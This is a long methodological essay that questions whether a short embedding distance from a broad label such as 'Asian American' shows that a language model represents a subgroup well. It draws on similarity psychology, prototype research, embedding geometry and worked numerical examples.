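Every distance in the audit is symmetric, so if Hmong answers are 0.24 from Asian American answers, Asian American answers are 0.24 from Hmong answers. People's judgements of similarity are often asymmetric. Tversky gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, in which one country was more prominent than the other, and asked which country they preferred to describe as similar to the other. Sixty-six chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. When two further groups of 77 rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, average similarity ratings were higher when the less prominent country was compared to the prominent one than the other way round.

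His explanation is the contrast model. If A is the set of features of item a, and B is the set of features of item b, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The first term covers the features a and b share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the item they are asked about, so a's distinctive features get more weight than b's (α is larger than β), and the order of the comparison matters.

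In the audit's lists of health conditions, for example, the Hmong and Asian American lists share 16 conditions, while 24 are only on the Hmong list and 9 are only on the Asian American list. Suppose f counts conditions and the weights are θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, which are invented for this example. The similarity of Hmong to Asian American is then 16 − 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 9 = −5, and the similarity of Asian American to Hmong is 16 − 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 24 = 4. The Korean list has 25 conditions and shares 19 with the Asian American list, so each list has 6 of its own and the similarity is 13 in both directions.

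The weights matter less than the two counts, which raise different concerns. The 9 missing conditions might be general advice that Hmong users should have received. The 24 extra conditions might be useful information about Hmong Americans, stereotypes, or padding. A symmetric distance adds the two counts together, but an auditor could report them separately without extra data.

Tversky also found that people's judgments of similarity depend on the other options. He asked 35 people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, and 49% chose Sweden. For another 35 people he replaced Poland with Norway, and Sweden's share fell to 14% while Hungary's rose from 36% to 60%. The map distances in the GPT-3.5 audit also depend on which other groups are included, but the cause is arithmetical. The formula divides by each topic cluster's share across all the groups, so removing the Okinawan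 answers would change the Korean distance even if the Korean and Asian American answers stayed the same.

### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from a short distance to good representation seems to go like this:

1. The vectors capture what the answers say.
2. The answers for the reference category are a sound standard.
3. If a model serves a subgroup well, its answers for that subgroup will resemble the standard.
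4. So a short distance shows that the model represents the subgroup well.

Decent evidence supports premise 1. Encoders tend to put texts on related subjects near each other. In the GPT-3.5 audit, the topic distances and Kendall's tau, which uses no embeddings, also showed roughly the same subgroups to be closest.

However, two answers can share a subject and give different advice, such as "start screening at 40" and "start screening at 50".

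*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. Likewise, answers can match the reference category in subject matter but differ from it in accuracy or urgency, and a single distance score combines all of these. Word frequency and the geometry of the embedding space also distort the vectors themselves.

The case for premise 2 is that people collect more data, and write more text, about broad categories than about small subgroups. A model has probably seen far more about Asian Americans than about Bhutanese Americans, so its answers for the broad category could be its most reliable. They are also easy to collect and need no medical review.

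The distance calculation doesn't check whether the reference answers are correct. If they contain a mistake, a subgroup's answers move closer to the reference when they repeat it and further away when they correct it.

A standard can also leave people out from the start. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They picked one with a small Black and foreign-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and then excluded Black residents from their results. One table reports schoolchildren's responses to the statement that the white race is the best on earth, with a note that Black pupils' answers are omitted. Many readers took the book as a portrait of America, but it did not describe Muncie's Black families,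 whether or not they lived much like the families in it.

Premise 3 is right for some questions. If someone mentions that they are Hmong American and asks how to change a tyre, the answer should be the same as for anyone else, and any distance beyond random variation is a bad sign. Even in health, much good advice applies to everyone, and members of a subgroup could legitimately complain if their answers left out diabetes and heart disease.

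A large distance can also be a useful warning. It may result from neglect, where the model was trained on little text about a group and produces something thin or garbled, or from exoticism, where its output overemphasizes whatever makes the group seem foreign. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, cited by Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues, found that language models' portraits of people from particular demographic groups were more stereotyped than portraits written by humans.

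The paper's lists contain a possible example of exoticism. Dengue fever, a mosquito-borne tropical disease, appears for Malaysian and Indonesian Americans but not in the reference list. This may reflect the risk of infection when visiting relatives, or GPT-3.5 may have described Malaysia and Indonesia instead of Americans with roots there. Distance would have been a poor warning sign in the Malaysian case, since Malaysian is the fifth closest subgroup on the map.

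The main objection to premise 3 is that a large distance has a third possible cause, a real difference between the group and the reference category. Several Southeast Asian groups were far from the reference partly because GPT-3.5 correctly mentioned trauma. An auditor can't distinguish a real difference from a stereotype by distance alone, and can at most use it to decide which answers to read first.

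The argument also infers good service from a short distance, although premise 3 is only that good service leads to a short distance. Similarly, healthy people have a temperature of about 37°C, but so do many ill people. Even if all three premises were true, they would only support treating a long distance as a sign of trouble. To conclude anything favourable from a short distance, the auditor would also need to know that badly served groups rarely end up close to the reference.

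### Two imaginary models

If a model ignored the subgroup's name and always gave the answer for "Asian American", the subgroups it served badly would still be close to the category. For a question about how common diabetes is, its output would always be 11.5%, the overall rate from Koyama and colleagues' surveys. Suppose a second model gives each subgroup its own rate from the same surveys.

The table treats those survey estimates as the subgroups' true rates. "Distance" is the gap between the model's answer and 11.5%, and "error" is the gap between the model's answer and the subgroup's true rate, both in percentage points.

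| Subgroup | Actual rate | Distance, first model | Error, first model | Distance, second model | Error, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 15.2% | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Indian | 14.7% | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Chinese | 7.0% | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 6.3% | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |

The first model gets a perfect distance score for every subgroup, even though its outputs contain nothing specific to any of them. The second model makes no errors but scores worse for every subgroup.

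No real chatbot is likely to ignore names completely, and an auditor who read the answers would notice. But the same trade-off applies to models in between. Let r be the reference figure and t the true figure for a subgroup, and suppose the model answers

a = r + k(t − r)

Let k be the fraction of the true gap between the subgroup and the reference category that the model's output reflects. At k = 0 the model gives the subgroup the same figure as the reference category, and at k = 1 it gives the correct figure. The output's distance from the reference is k times the true gap, and its error is (1 − k) times the true gap. For k between 0 and 1 these add up to the true gap, so moving the output closer to the reference increases the error by the same amount. At k = 0.5, the model gives Filipino users a figure of 13.35%, which is 1.85 percentage points from the reference and 1.85 from the correct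 figure.

When k is above 1, the model exaggerates the subgroup's difference from the category. At k = 2, its estimate of the share of Filipino adults with diabetes is 18.9%, which is off by 3.7 points, the same error as ignoring the subgroup altogether. In that range, a shorter distance would mean a better answer. But an auditor who knows only the distance can't tell whether k is above or below 1, and a developer who trained a model to minimise the distance would push k below 1 and towards 0.

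### What a known difference implies

The distance becomes more informative if the auditor also knows how far a subgroup ought to be from the reference. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Now let r, t and a stand for whole profiles: the reference answers, the correct profile for the subgroup and the model's answers for it. Then

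d(t, r) ≤ d(t, a) + d(a, r)

and subtracting d(a, r) from both sides gives

d(t, a) ≥ d(t, r) − d(a, r)

For example, a subgroup's correct profile might lie 0.50 from the reference answers, while the model's answers lie 0.10 from them. By the triangle inequality, the model's answers are then between 0.40 (0.50 − 0.10) and 0.60 (0.50 + 0.10) from the correct profile, so in this case their short distance from the reference answers proves that the error is large.

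The rule also applies when a model exaggerates the subgroup's distance from the reference. If the model's answers were 0.90 from the reference and the correct profile were still 0.50 from it, the error would again be at least 0.40. An accurate model's answers must therefore be as far from the reference as the correct profile is.

The model's answers must be the correct distance from the reference, but that is not sufficient, because they may differ from it in the wrong direction. Suppose the reference figure for diabetes is 11.5%, the true rate among Filipino adults is 15.2%, and the model's answer for them is 7.8%. The answer and the true rate are both 3.7 points from the reference, but on opposite sides. The answer is therefore wrong by 7.4 points, and a high-risk group is told that its risk is low. A single percentage can differ from the reference in only one wrong direction, while an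 embedding with hundreds of dimensions can do so in infinitely many.

The inequality also shows why short distances for every subgroup are a strange goal. Two subgroups that are each within 0.10 of the reference can be at most 0.20 from each other, so shorter distances require more similar answers. But accurate answers must differ where the subgroups do. The Filipino and Vietnamese diabetes rates, for example, are 8.9 points apart, so a model that reports both correctly will be at least 4.45 points from any reference figure for at least one of the two groups.

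Euclidean distance, the angle between two vectors and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence all obey the triangle inequality, but cosine distance doesn't. For three vectors that point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the second is 1 − cos 45°, or about 0.29, and the distance from the second to the third is the same. These add up to about 0.59, but the distance from the first to the third is 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence without the square root can also violate the inequality.

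An auditor with cosine distances can still get a valid bound by first converting them to angles. Distances of 0.50 and 0.10 correspond to angles of 60 and about 25.8 degrees, so the model's answers are at least 34.2 degrees from the truth, a cosine distance of about 0.17. Subtracting the cosine distances directly would give 0.40, which greatly overstates the minimum error. For Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.50 and 0.10, taking square roots, subtracting and squaring the result gives a minimum of about 0.15.

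People's impressions of similarity may not follow the rule either. Tversky adapts an example from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The bound on calculated distances doesn't apply to a reader's sense that two sets of answers are much alike.

Using the bound requires knowing how far the correct profile is from the reference. This usually means building that profile from medical evidence and processing it with the same encoder or topic sorting as the answers. An auditor who has done that can measure the model's error directly, without the reference distance. The bound is mainly useful to outsiders who have a study's published distances but not the answers used to compute them.

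## What the reference category stands for

An auditor who measures each subgroup's distance from "Asian American" presumably wants the label to stand for Asian Americans as a whole. But people who use a broad label tend to picture particular members of the category, and a model trained on their writing may reflect this. The subgroups closest to the label could then simply be the ones people picture when they use it.

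### Who Americans and Britons see as typically Asian

*Perceived prototypicality of Asian subgroups* (Goh and McCue, 2021) reports three studies with 849 non-Asian people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, participants saw 30 photographs of East Asian, South Asian and white people and rated how likely each person was to be Asian. In the second, they rated how Asian 12 subgroups were. Americans rated East and Southeast Asians higher than Britons did, and Britons rated South Asians higher than Americans did. *Diversity Overlooked* (Koldas, 2021), an article from the researchers' college, reports that Americans put East and Southeast Asians at the top of the list of 12, while Britons put South Asians there.

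In the third study, Americans and Britons rated how foreign the same 12 subgroups seemed, with Canadians added for comparison. Both groups rated Canadians the least foreign, followed by East Asians among the Americans and South Asians among the Britons. Goh's explanation is that Americans' idea of who is Asian grew out of events such as the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, the internment of Japanese Americans and the wars in Korea and Vietnam, while Britons' idea grew out of colonial rule in India.

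Later American studies agree about East Asians but are less consistent about other groups. In *The Distribution of Asian American Scholarship Awards*, Vinluan, Maddox and Remedios (2026) showed participants application essays attributed to a Chinese, an Indian and a Filipino student, rotating the essays so that each appeared under all three ethnicities. Participants rated how typically Asian they imagined each student looked, from 1 to 7. The Chinese student averaged 5.52, the Filipino student 4.96 and the Indian student 4.60. A second study gave nearly the same figures.

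The consequences of these perceptions are less certain. In the first study, participants also thought the Chinese student was more deserving of a scholarship for Asian Americans. The researchers expected this advantage to disappear for a scholarship open to everyone, but the second study found no significant difference between the two kinds of award. They also describe an experiment by Pejic and Deska (2025), in *Narrow prototypes of Asian subgroups in the United States*, in which people found reports of anti-Asian hate crimes more credible when the victim was East Asian rather than South Asian.

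Survey researchers face a version of the auditor's problem. A well-known finding in psychology is that Americans stereotype Asian Americans as highly competent. Goh, Lei and Zou (2023), in *Positioning Asian Americans in social cognition*, suggest that participants may have taken the label to mean East Asian Americans, since Vietnamese and Filipino Americans report being stereotyped as low achievers. If so, the finding applies to only part of the category.

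### Do GPT-3.5's answers reflect the same prototype?

In the GPT-3.5 audit, Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean answers were consistently among the closest to the "Asian American" ones, which fits the American prototype. Vinluan and colleagues cite a review of psychology articles on Asian identity in which 70% of the Asian participants were of East Asian descent, 18% South Asian and 12% Southeast Asian. A language model could have acquired the prototype from such articles, where the word "Asian" would appear mostly in connection with East Asians.

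This is an inference, because the audit didn't test where the "Asian American" answers came from. It also fits the results imperfectly. Goh and McCue's American participants saw Southeast Asians as typically Asian too, but answers for most Southeast Asian subgroups were far from the reference in the audit. Indian answers were far from it by one measure and close by another. Another possible explanation is that medical research on Asian Americans has concentrated on East Asian patients, which would affect health answers even if the model had no general representation of a typical Asian person. Or the main health concerns of Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean Americans may really be closer to those of Asian Americans overall.

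An auditor could test the prototype explanation by changing the country. In Britain, "Asian" commonly means South Asian, so answers for "British Asian" should be closest to those for British Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. If answers for British Chinese and British Koreans were still closest, a national prototype would be a poor explanation.

### Why "people" is closer to men than to women

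In *A sociohistorical model of intersectional social category prototypes*, Lei, Foster-Hanson and Goh review a theory that predicts this kind of narrowing in general. When a label doesn't specify a trait such as race or gender, people assume their culture's default. An American who hears "women" will tend to think of white women, and one who hears "Black people" will tend to think of Black men.

The largest test with embeddings concerns the broadest category, "people". Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used word vectors trained on the May 2017 Common Crawl, a collection of more than 630 billion words from nearly three billion web pages. They calculated the cosine similarity between each of 30 words for people (such as "person" and "humanity") and each of 38 words for women and 36 for men. For scale, "scientist" has a similarity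 of 0.77 with "researcher" and 0.20 with "smart".

Words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, a medium effect size by the usual conventions. For comparison, the association of science with men and the arts with women in word vectors has an effect size of 1.24.

Two more studies replaced the words for people with words that describe them. Vectors for 538 personality traits were closer to words for men, with an effect size of 0.29. The effect size was 0.19 for a separate list of 178 traits and 0.26 for 252 verbs for what people do or what others do to them.

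Words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "compassionate", than to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. Bailey and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry. If writers treat men as people in general, they will use words for men alongside any trait a person can have, but words for women alongside a narrower range of traits.

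The result held up under several checks. The pattern was the same with vectors from a different training method and with vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes. Removing words like "he" and "man", which writers sometimes use for people of either sex, made no real difference. The web pages also did not mention men significantly more often than women.

Bailey and colleagues read these numbers as a bias in the concept of a person. Women and men each make up about half of humanity, so a neutral concept would be equally close to both. If the distance measured how well a subgroup is represented, the same numbers would mean that men are well represented in the category "people". The distance between "he" and "humanity" is evidence about the reference category, and it doesn't show whether the internet describes men accurately.

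The closer group does benefit in one sense. The researchers argue that when decision-makers think of men when planning for "people", women's health and safety suffer. Similarly, if the answers for "Asian American" are close to accurate answers for Korean Americans, a Korean American who types only "Asian American" will get advice that suits them fairly well, but a Hmong American may not. The reference distance can help show whom the broad answer suits, provided the auditor has already checked that the subgroup answers are accurate. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues instead used the distance to judge the subgroup answers themselves.

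### "American" and white faces

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, found a similar bias in CLIP, SLIP and BLIP, three models that process both pictures and text. These models represent photographs and phrases as vectors in the same space, so a researcher can measure how close a face is to a word. The photographs came from a database of 597 volunteers in the United States, who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latina/o or White.

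One test compared the faces with eight words for an in-group, such as "we" and "ourselves", and eight for an out-group, such as "they" and "others". In all three models, White faces were more strongly associated with the in-group words than Asian faces, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.64. The results for other groups were less consistent. CLIP showed no significant difference between White and Black faces, and in SLIP, Latina/o faces were closer to "we" than White faces.

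BLIP can also answer questions about a picture. When asked "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 97% of the White volunteers, 68% of the Black ones, 61% of the Latina/o ones and 3% of the Asian ones. When asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers. These models are several years old, but they illustrate the problem with the measure. An auditor who used "American" as the reference category would conclude that White Americans are the best represented, whereas Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models' representation of "American" is distorted.

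The models may simply have learned the demographics of the United States, where white people are the largest racial group. The researchers doubt this because, when asked to pick the faces that best matched each state, the models generally chose too many Asian and Black faces compared with the census. But the pool of photographs had equal numbers from the four groups, so choosing at random would also produce too many faces from small groups, which weakens the researchers' argument. Demographics can't explain the gender result, because men don't outnumber women by enough.

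### Why a heavily weighted group is close by construction

The effect of a lopsided reference category is easy to calculate if its profile is a weighted mixture of the profiles of its members. Say that group g has weight w, and that everyone else has the average profile o and the remaining weight. The reference profile is then

r = w g + (1 − w) o

Total variation distance is a simple way to compare two lists of topic shares. It takes the difference on each topic, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the result:

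TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It is 0 for identical shares and 1 when the lists have no topic in common. Subtracting g from both sides of the mixture gives r − g = (1 − w)(o − g), and therefore

TV(r, g) = (1 − w) × TV(o, g)

A group's distance from the reference depends on how much the group differs from everyone else and on how much of the reference it makes up. If the group has a weight of 0.9 in the reference, its distance from the reference is only a tenth of its distance from everyone else.

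Take the imaginary Norlanders again, with new answers. Half of each subgroup's answers are general advice that all three subgroups get. The other half is about heart disease for Coast, depression for Hill and sleep for Lake. Each subgroup is then exactly 0.50 from the other two combined, whatever their relative sizes. Now suppose that "Norlander" makes the model think mainly of Coast people, so that its answers for the broad label are 70% Coast, 20% Hill and 10% Lake. The distances from the reference are:

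- Coast: 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15
- Hill: 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40
- Lake: 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45

Coast is by far the closest, although the three subgroups are equally distinctive.

The same formula holds for the straight-line distance between averaged embeddings. Cosine distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence also shrink as a group's weight grows, though not in exact proportion. Kendall's tau works on rankings, so it has no equivalent rule.

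A small group can also be close to the reference if it resembles a heavily weighted group. If a tiny fourth subgroup got the same answers as Coast, it would also be 0.15 from the reference, despite contributing almost nothing to it. Taiwanese Americans are a small group, but in the audit their answers may have been so close to the "Asian American" ones because they resembled the Chinese ones.

### Comparing the weights with the population

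If GPT-3.5's "Asian American" answers reflected the actual population, Indian Americans would have the largest weight. In *Misperceptions of Asian Subgroup Representation in STEM*, Vinluan and Kraus (2025) use 2023 Census Bureau data to report the population shares of the six largest subgroups. They also asked 981 people in the United States to guess how many of 100 randomly chosen Asian Americans would belong to each subgroup.

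The last two columns of the table show what the mixture formula gives for these figures if each subgroup is at a distance of 0.50 from everyone else, as in the Norlander example, so that only the weights differ.

| Subgroup | Actual share | Average guess | Distance, actual weights | Distance, guessed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 33% | 19.7% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 23% | 25.1% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
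| Filipino | 12% | 12.0% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Korean | 8% | 12.0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Vietnamese | 6% | 10.0% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Japanese | 5% | 12.3% | 0.48 | 0.44 |

With the subgroups' actual shares, Indian Americans are closest to the reference and Japanese Americans are furthest from it. With people's guesses, Chinese Americans are closest. People guessed more than double the actual Japanese share and about 40% less than the actual Indian share. Asian participants also misjudged the subgroups' shares of advanced science and engineering degrees, so even members of the category can have an inaccurate picture of it.

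The audit's rankings don't match the subgroups' population sizes. Indian and Filipino answers each came last on one measure, although those subgroups are the largest and third-largest. The Japanese subgroup is the smallest of the six, but its answers came third by tau.

This makes it unlikely that the reference is a population-weighted average of equally distinctive subgroups, but it doesn't determine the weights. Indian answers with a weight of 0.33 would still be 0.54 from the reference if they were unusually distinctive, at 0.80 from everyone else's. Japanese answers with a weight of only 0.05 would be 0.29 from the reference if they were 0.30 from everyone else's.

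An auditor who has the model's answers can estimate the weights by finding the mixture of subgroup profiles closest to the "Asian American" profile. The match will probably not be exact, because a model may say things about Asian Americans in general that it says about no subgroup. The size of the mismatch would show how far to trust the mixture formula.

### Distance as a sign of stereotyping

Two studies of how models portray people also measure distance from a default, but interpret a long distance differently. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 2,700 first-person descriptions of people from 15 combinations of race and gender. Linguists call a group "unmarked" if speakers treat it as the default and tend not to mention it. The researchers took White people and men as the unmarked groups, partly because of the work by Bailey and by Wolfe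 and their colleagues. They looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of other groups.

GPT-4 described an Asian woman as having "almond-shaped eyes" and a "petite frame". Cheng and colleagues argue that such words, though they can sound complimentary, reduce people to a stock image. As a check, they also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to find the words that set each group apart. In the GPT-3.5 health audit, which uses this formula among others, a high value counts as a sign of weak representation.

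Both approaches treat a large distance from the reference category as a sign of a problem. One interprets it as weak representation, which suggests neglect, while Cheng and colleagues were looking for exoticism. More material specific to the group would help with neglect but could make exoticism worse. *Marked Personas* also lists the words responsible for the distance, so a reader can judge which problem is present.

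In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) distinguish difference from exaggeration. They had GPT-4 write comments and interview answers as various kinds of people ("personas") on various topics, and compared the results with two defaults. One default has a topic but no particular persona, such as a comment by "a person" about health. The other has a persona but no topic, which tends to bring out the traits the model most strongly associates with the group.

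The first step asks whether a program can tell the persona's comments from those of "a person", using their embeddings. If it can't, the comments aren't a caricature. If it can, the second step uses words typical of each default to draw a line V through the embedding space, running from the topic to the persona. The exaggeration score is

(cₛ − cₜ) / (cₚ − cₜ)

where cₛ is the average cosine similarity between the comments and V, cₜ is the same figure for the topic-only default, and cₚ is the figure for the persona-only default. With values of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the comments have moved 60% of the way from discussing the topic to performing the persona.

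The first step was nearly useless for ranking groups, because in the interviews the program identified every persona with more than 95% accuracy on average. The second step was more informative. In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. Later researchers have also used both scores. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, reproduces the experiment with GPT-3.5.

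Health had the highest exaggeration score of any topic, and exaggeration fell as the health topics became more specific. The health audit's prompt was about "important health issues" in general, so it may have led to more stereotyped answers than a narrower question would have. But the exaggeration scores come from GPT-4 writing forum comments, which is a different task from giving advice.

The second result is that groups close to the default can still be stereotyped. Asian personas and women had fairly low exaggeration scores, but the comments GPT-4 wrote as a woman contained stereotypes, including delight at a new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't make a portrayal acceptable, and say they aim to capture relevant differences between groups, not erase them.

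### How the result changes with the reference

An auditor can choose among at least four references, and each one answers a different question.

When the reference is the broad label "Asian American," distance from it shows how much the answers change when the user names a subgroup instead of the category. This makes it the obvious choice for studying what users lose by being vague. But the auditor doesn't control how much weight each subgroup has in the answers for the broad label. Those weights may reflect a prototype of the category, and they may change from one model to the next.

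The auditor can use answers to a prompt that names no group as the reference, which shows how much naming any group changes the answers. This reference isn't neutral either. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP labelled faces as "a photo of a person" or with a race or ethnicity. CLIP gave the "person" label to 47.9% of White faces and to 5.0% or less of faces in each other group. If a chatbot has a similar default, distance from its unlabelled answers is partly distance from its answers for White users.

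The reference category can stand for the majority group. *Marked Personas* explicitly uses White people as the reference for race. This choice suits a study of how a model treats minorities differently from the majority. It would be a poor standard for health advice, because it would penalise a model for mentioning any risk that the majority doesn't share.

The reference can be a **population-weighted average**. The auditor ignores the model's answers for the broad label and averages its answers for the subgroups, weighted by census share. These weights are public and don't depend on the model's prototype, but large groups still have a built-in advantage.

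The Norlander example can show all four. Suppose the actual population is 20% Coast, 50% Hill and 30% Lake. Without a label, the model's answers are 80% general advice and 20% about sleep. For the country's majority group, they are 60% general advice, 30% about sleep and 10% about depression. The answers for the three subgroups stay the same throughout, and the table gives their total variation distances.

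| Reference | Coast | Hill | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad label | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| No label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Majority group | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Population-weighted average | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Coast is closest to the broad label, Lake is closest to both the unlabelled answers and the majority group's answers, and Hill is closest to the weighted average.

The auditor can easily remove the built-in advantage in the last row by leaving each subgroup out of its own reference and comparing it with the weighted average of the others. This is the same as dividing the subgroup's distance by 1 − w. The result is 0.50 for Coast (0.40/0.8), Hill (0.25/0.5) and Lake (0.35/0.7), as expected, because the example makes the subgroups equally distinctive.

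## How word frequency and vector geometry distort the distance

The subgroup closest to "Asian American" may be the one people picture when they use the label, but it may also be close for reasons unrelated to the groups. A name's vector depends partly on how often people write the name and on how the encoder builds vectors, so two names can be close because of how the encoder handles rare words.

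### How a rare name ends up close to others

Much of the evidence comes from country names in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Newer encoders have largely replaced it for comparing texts, so the figures are dated, but they show how the distortion arises.

BERT tends to split rarer names into more pieces. It has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments, and it splits any other word into fragments, so "Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra". In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) checked the names of 193 countries. The 134 names that BERT kept whole appeared an average of about 75,000 times each in its training text. The 12 that it split into four or more pieces, such as Eswatini, averaged about 4,300 appearances. Frequency explained 38% of the variance in the number of pieces.

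A researcher then has to combine the pieces into one vector, usually by averaging, which preserves what the pieces have in common and cancels some of their differences. With averaging, split names had a higher average cosine similarity to one another (0.668) than whole names did (0.628). Switching to only the first piece of each name, a technical change unrelated to the countries, reversed the order, with 0.589 for split names and 0.625 for whole ones.

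Rare names also have less varied vectors. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) measured the smallest ball enclosing ten vectors of the same word, and more frequent words tended to have larger balls (a correlation of 0.63). They attribute this to BERT storing more information about the surrounding sentence in the vectors of common words. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to identify which of 30 sentences a vector came from. It was wrong 4.5% of the time for rare words and less than 0.07% of the time for common ones.

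As a result, rare names have similar embeddings. In the 2021 study, the United States had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one other country name, and Venezuela with 59 (or 51, according to a table in the same paper). In 2022, Zhou and colleagues used only the 134 names that are not split, so splitting could not explain the differences. France reached 0.7 with 21 other countries and Haiti with 59. Frequency explained 8% of the variance in a country's average similarity to the others. It explained 9% when the researchers placed every name in identical sentences, such as "I live in …", so the effect does not depend on differences in the surrounding text. Frequency also correlates with GDP (0.82), so the less distinct names tended to belong to poorer countries.

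Name frequency has a modest effect on similarity, explaining less than 10% of the variance. The average similarity was 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of names and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. Counting the pairs with similarity above 0.7 makes the effect look larger than it is.

Zhou and colleagues interpret these short distances as a harm, because a model is more likely to confuse countries whose names it barely distinguishes. An auditor who took a short distance as a sign of good representation would instead rate Haiti as better represented than France. Similarly, "Bhutanese American" could be close to "Asian American" because the encoder's training text contained too little about Bhutanese Americans to separate the two.

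Subtracting a frequency term is unlikely to fix this distortion. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's cosines with people's judgements of words in sentences. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, while a cutoff on cosine similarity put only 25% in that category. But adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

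### When all the vectors point the same way

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, which makes unrelated texts look alike. For example, the unrelated vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, while a related vector, (0.8, 0.6, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 with the first. Adding c to the last number of all three vectors changes the similarity of the unrelated pair to c²/(1 + c²) and that of the related pair to (0.8 + c²)/(1 + c²).

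| Shared component c | Unrelated pair | Related pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

A large shared component makes all the vectors look similar, so the gap between a related and an unrelated pair almost disappears. The order is still correct here because every vector received the same amount of it. If the amounts differ, the order can change. Suppose the reference category is (1, 0, 3), a related subgroup is (0.8, 0.6, 1) and an unrelated one is (0, 1, 3). The related subgroup has a similarity of 0.85 to the reference, and the unrelated one has 0.90.

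Encoders differ widely in how similar they rate unrelated texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random pairs of Reddit comments using three encoders. The average similarity was 0.924 with DeBERTa, which wasn't trained to compare sentences, and 0.520 and 0.111 with BGE and mpnet, which were. Two comments at a cosine distance of 0.10 would therefore be further apart than a typical random pair in DeBERTa, but very close together in mpnet. The cosine distances in the GPT-3.5 audit run from 0.10 to 0.25, and a reader can't tell whether those are large or small without knowing the distance between unrelated texts with the same encoder.

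### Does whitening change the conclusions?

One remedy is whitening, which rescales the vectors so that no direction dominates. The researcher subtracts the average vector μ from each vector x and then multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the vectors' numbers vary together:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening in effect divides the vectors' coordinates along each main direction by the standard deviation in that direction. If the variance in one direction is nine times the variance in another, whitening makes the two equal.

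Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied this to the Word Embedding Association Test. The test measures, for example, whether names common among white Americans are closer to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than names common among Black Americans are. They ran ten standard tests on seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, and estimated μ and Σ for each model from up to 100,000 words or sentences.

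Whitening reduced the average similarity between random vectors in GPT-2 from 0.997 to 0.001. Of the 70 test results, 12 lost statistical significance, 10 gained it and 48 kept the same status. Eight of the 12 that lost it were tests of race, but Ono and colleagues don't know why the losses were concentrated there. Some results changed sign. Before whitening, weapons appeared to be more strongly associated with pleasantness than musical instruments were in GPT-2 (an effect size of −0.87). Afterwards, musical instruments had the stronger association, as expected (1.05).

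The whitened results are more believable for GPT-2, because its cosines also matched people's ratings of word similarity much better after whitening. The evidence for whitening is weaker for other models. BERT's scores improved on word pairs but fell on sentence pairs. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025), full whitening hurt every model tested, while removing a single shared direction gave small gains in models with a large average vector.

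A partial correction can also mislead. Liu and Shu re-examined an experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from an AI. All three encoders showed that the AI-assisted stories were more alike. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall average vector and rescaled each result to length 1, all three showed the reverse. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so little remained of their vectors after the subtraction, and rescaling magnified that remainder.

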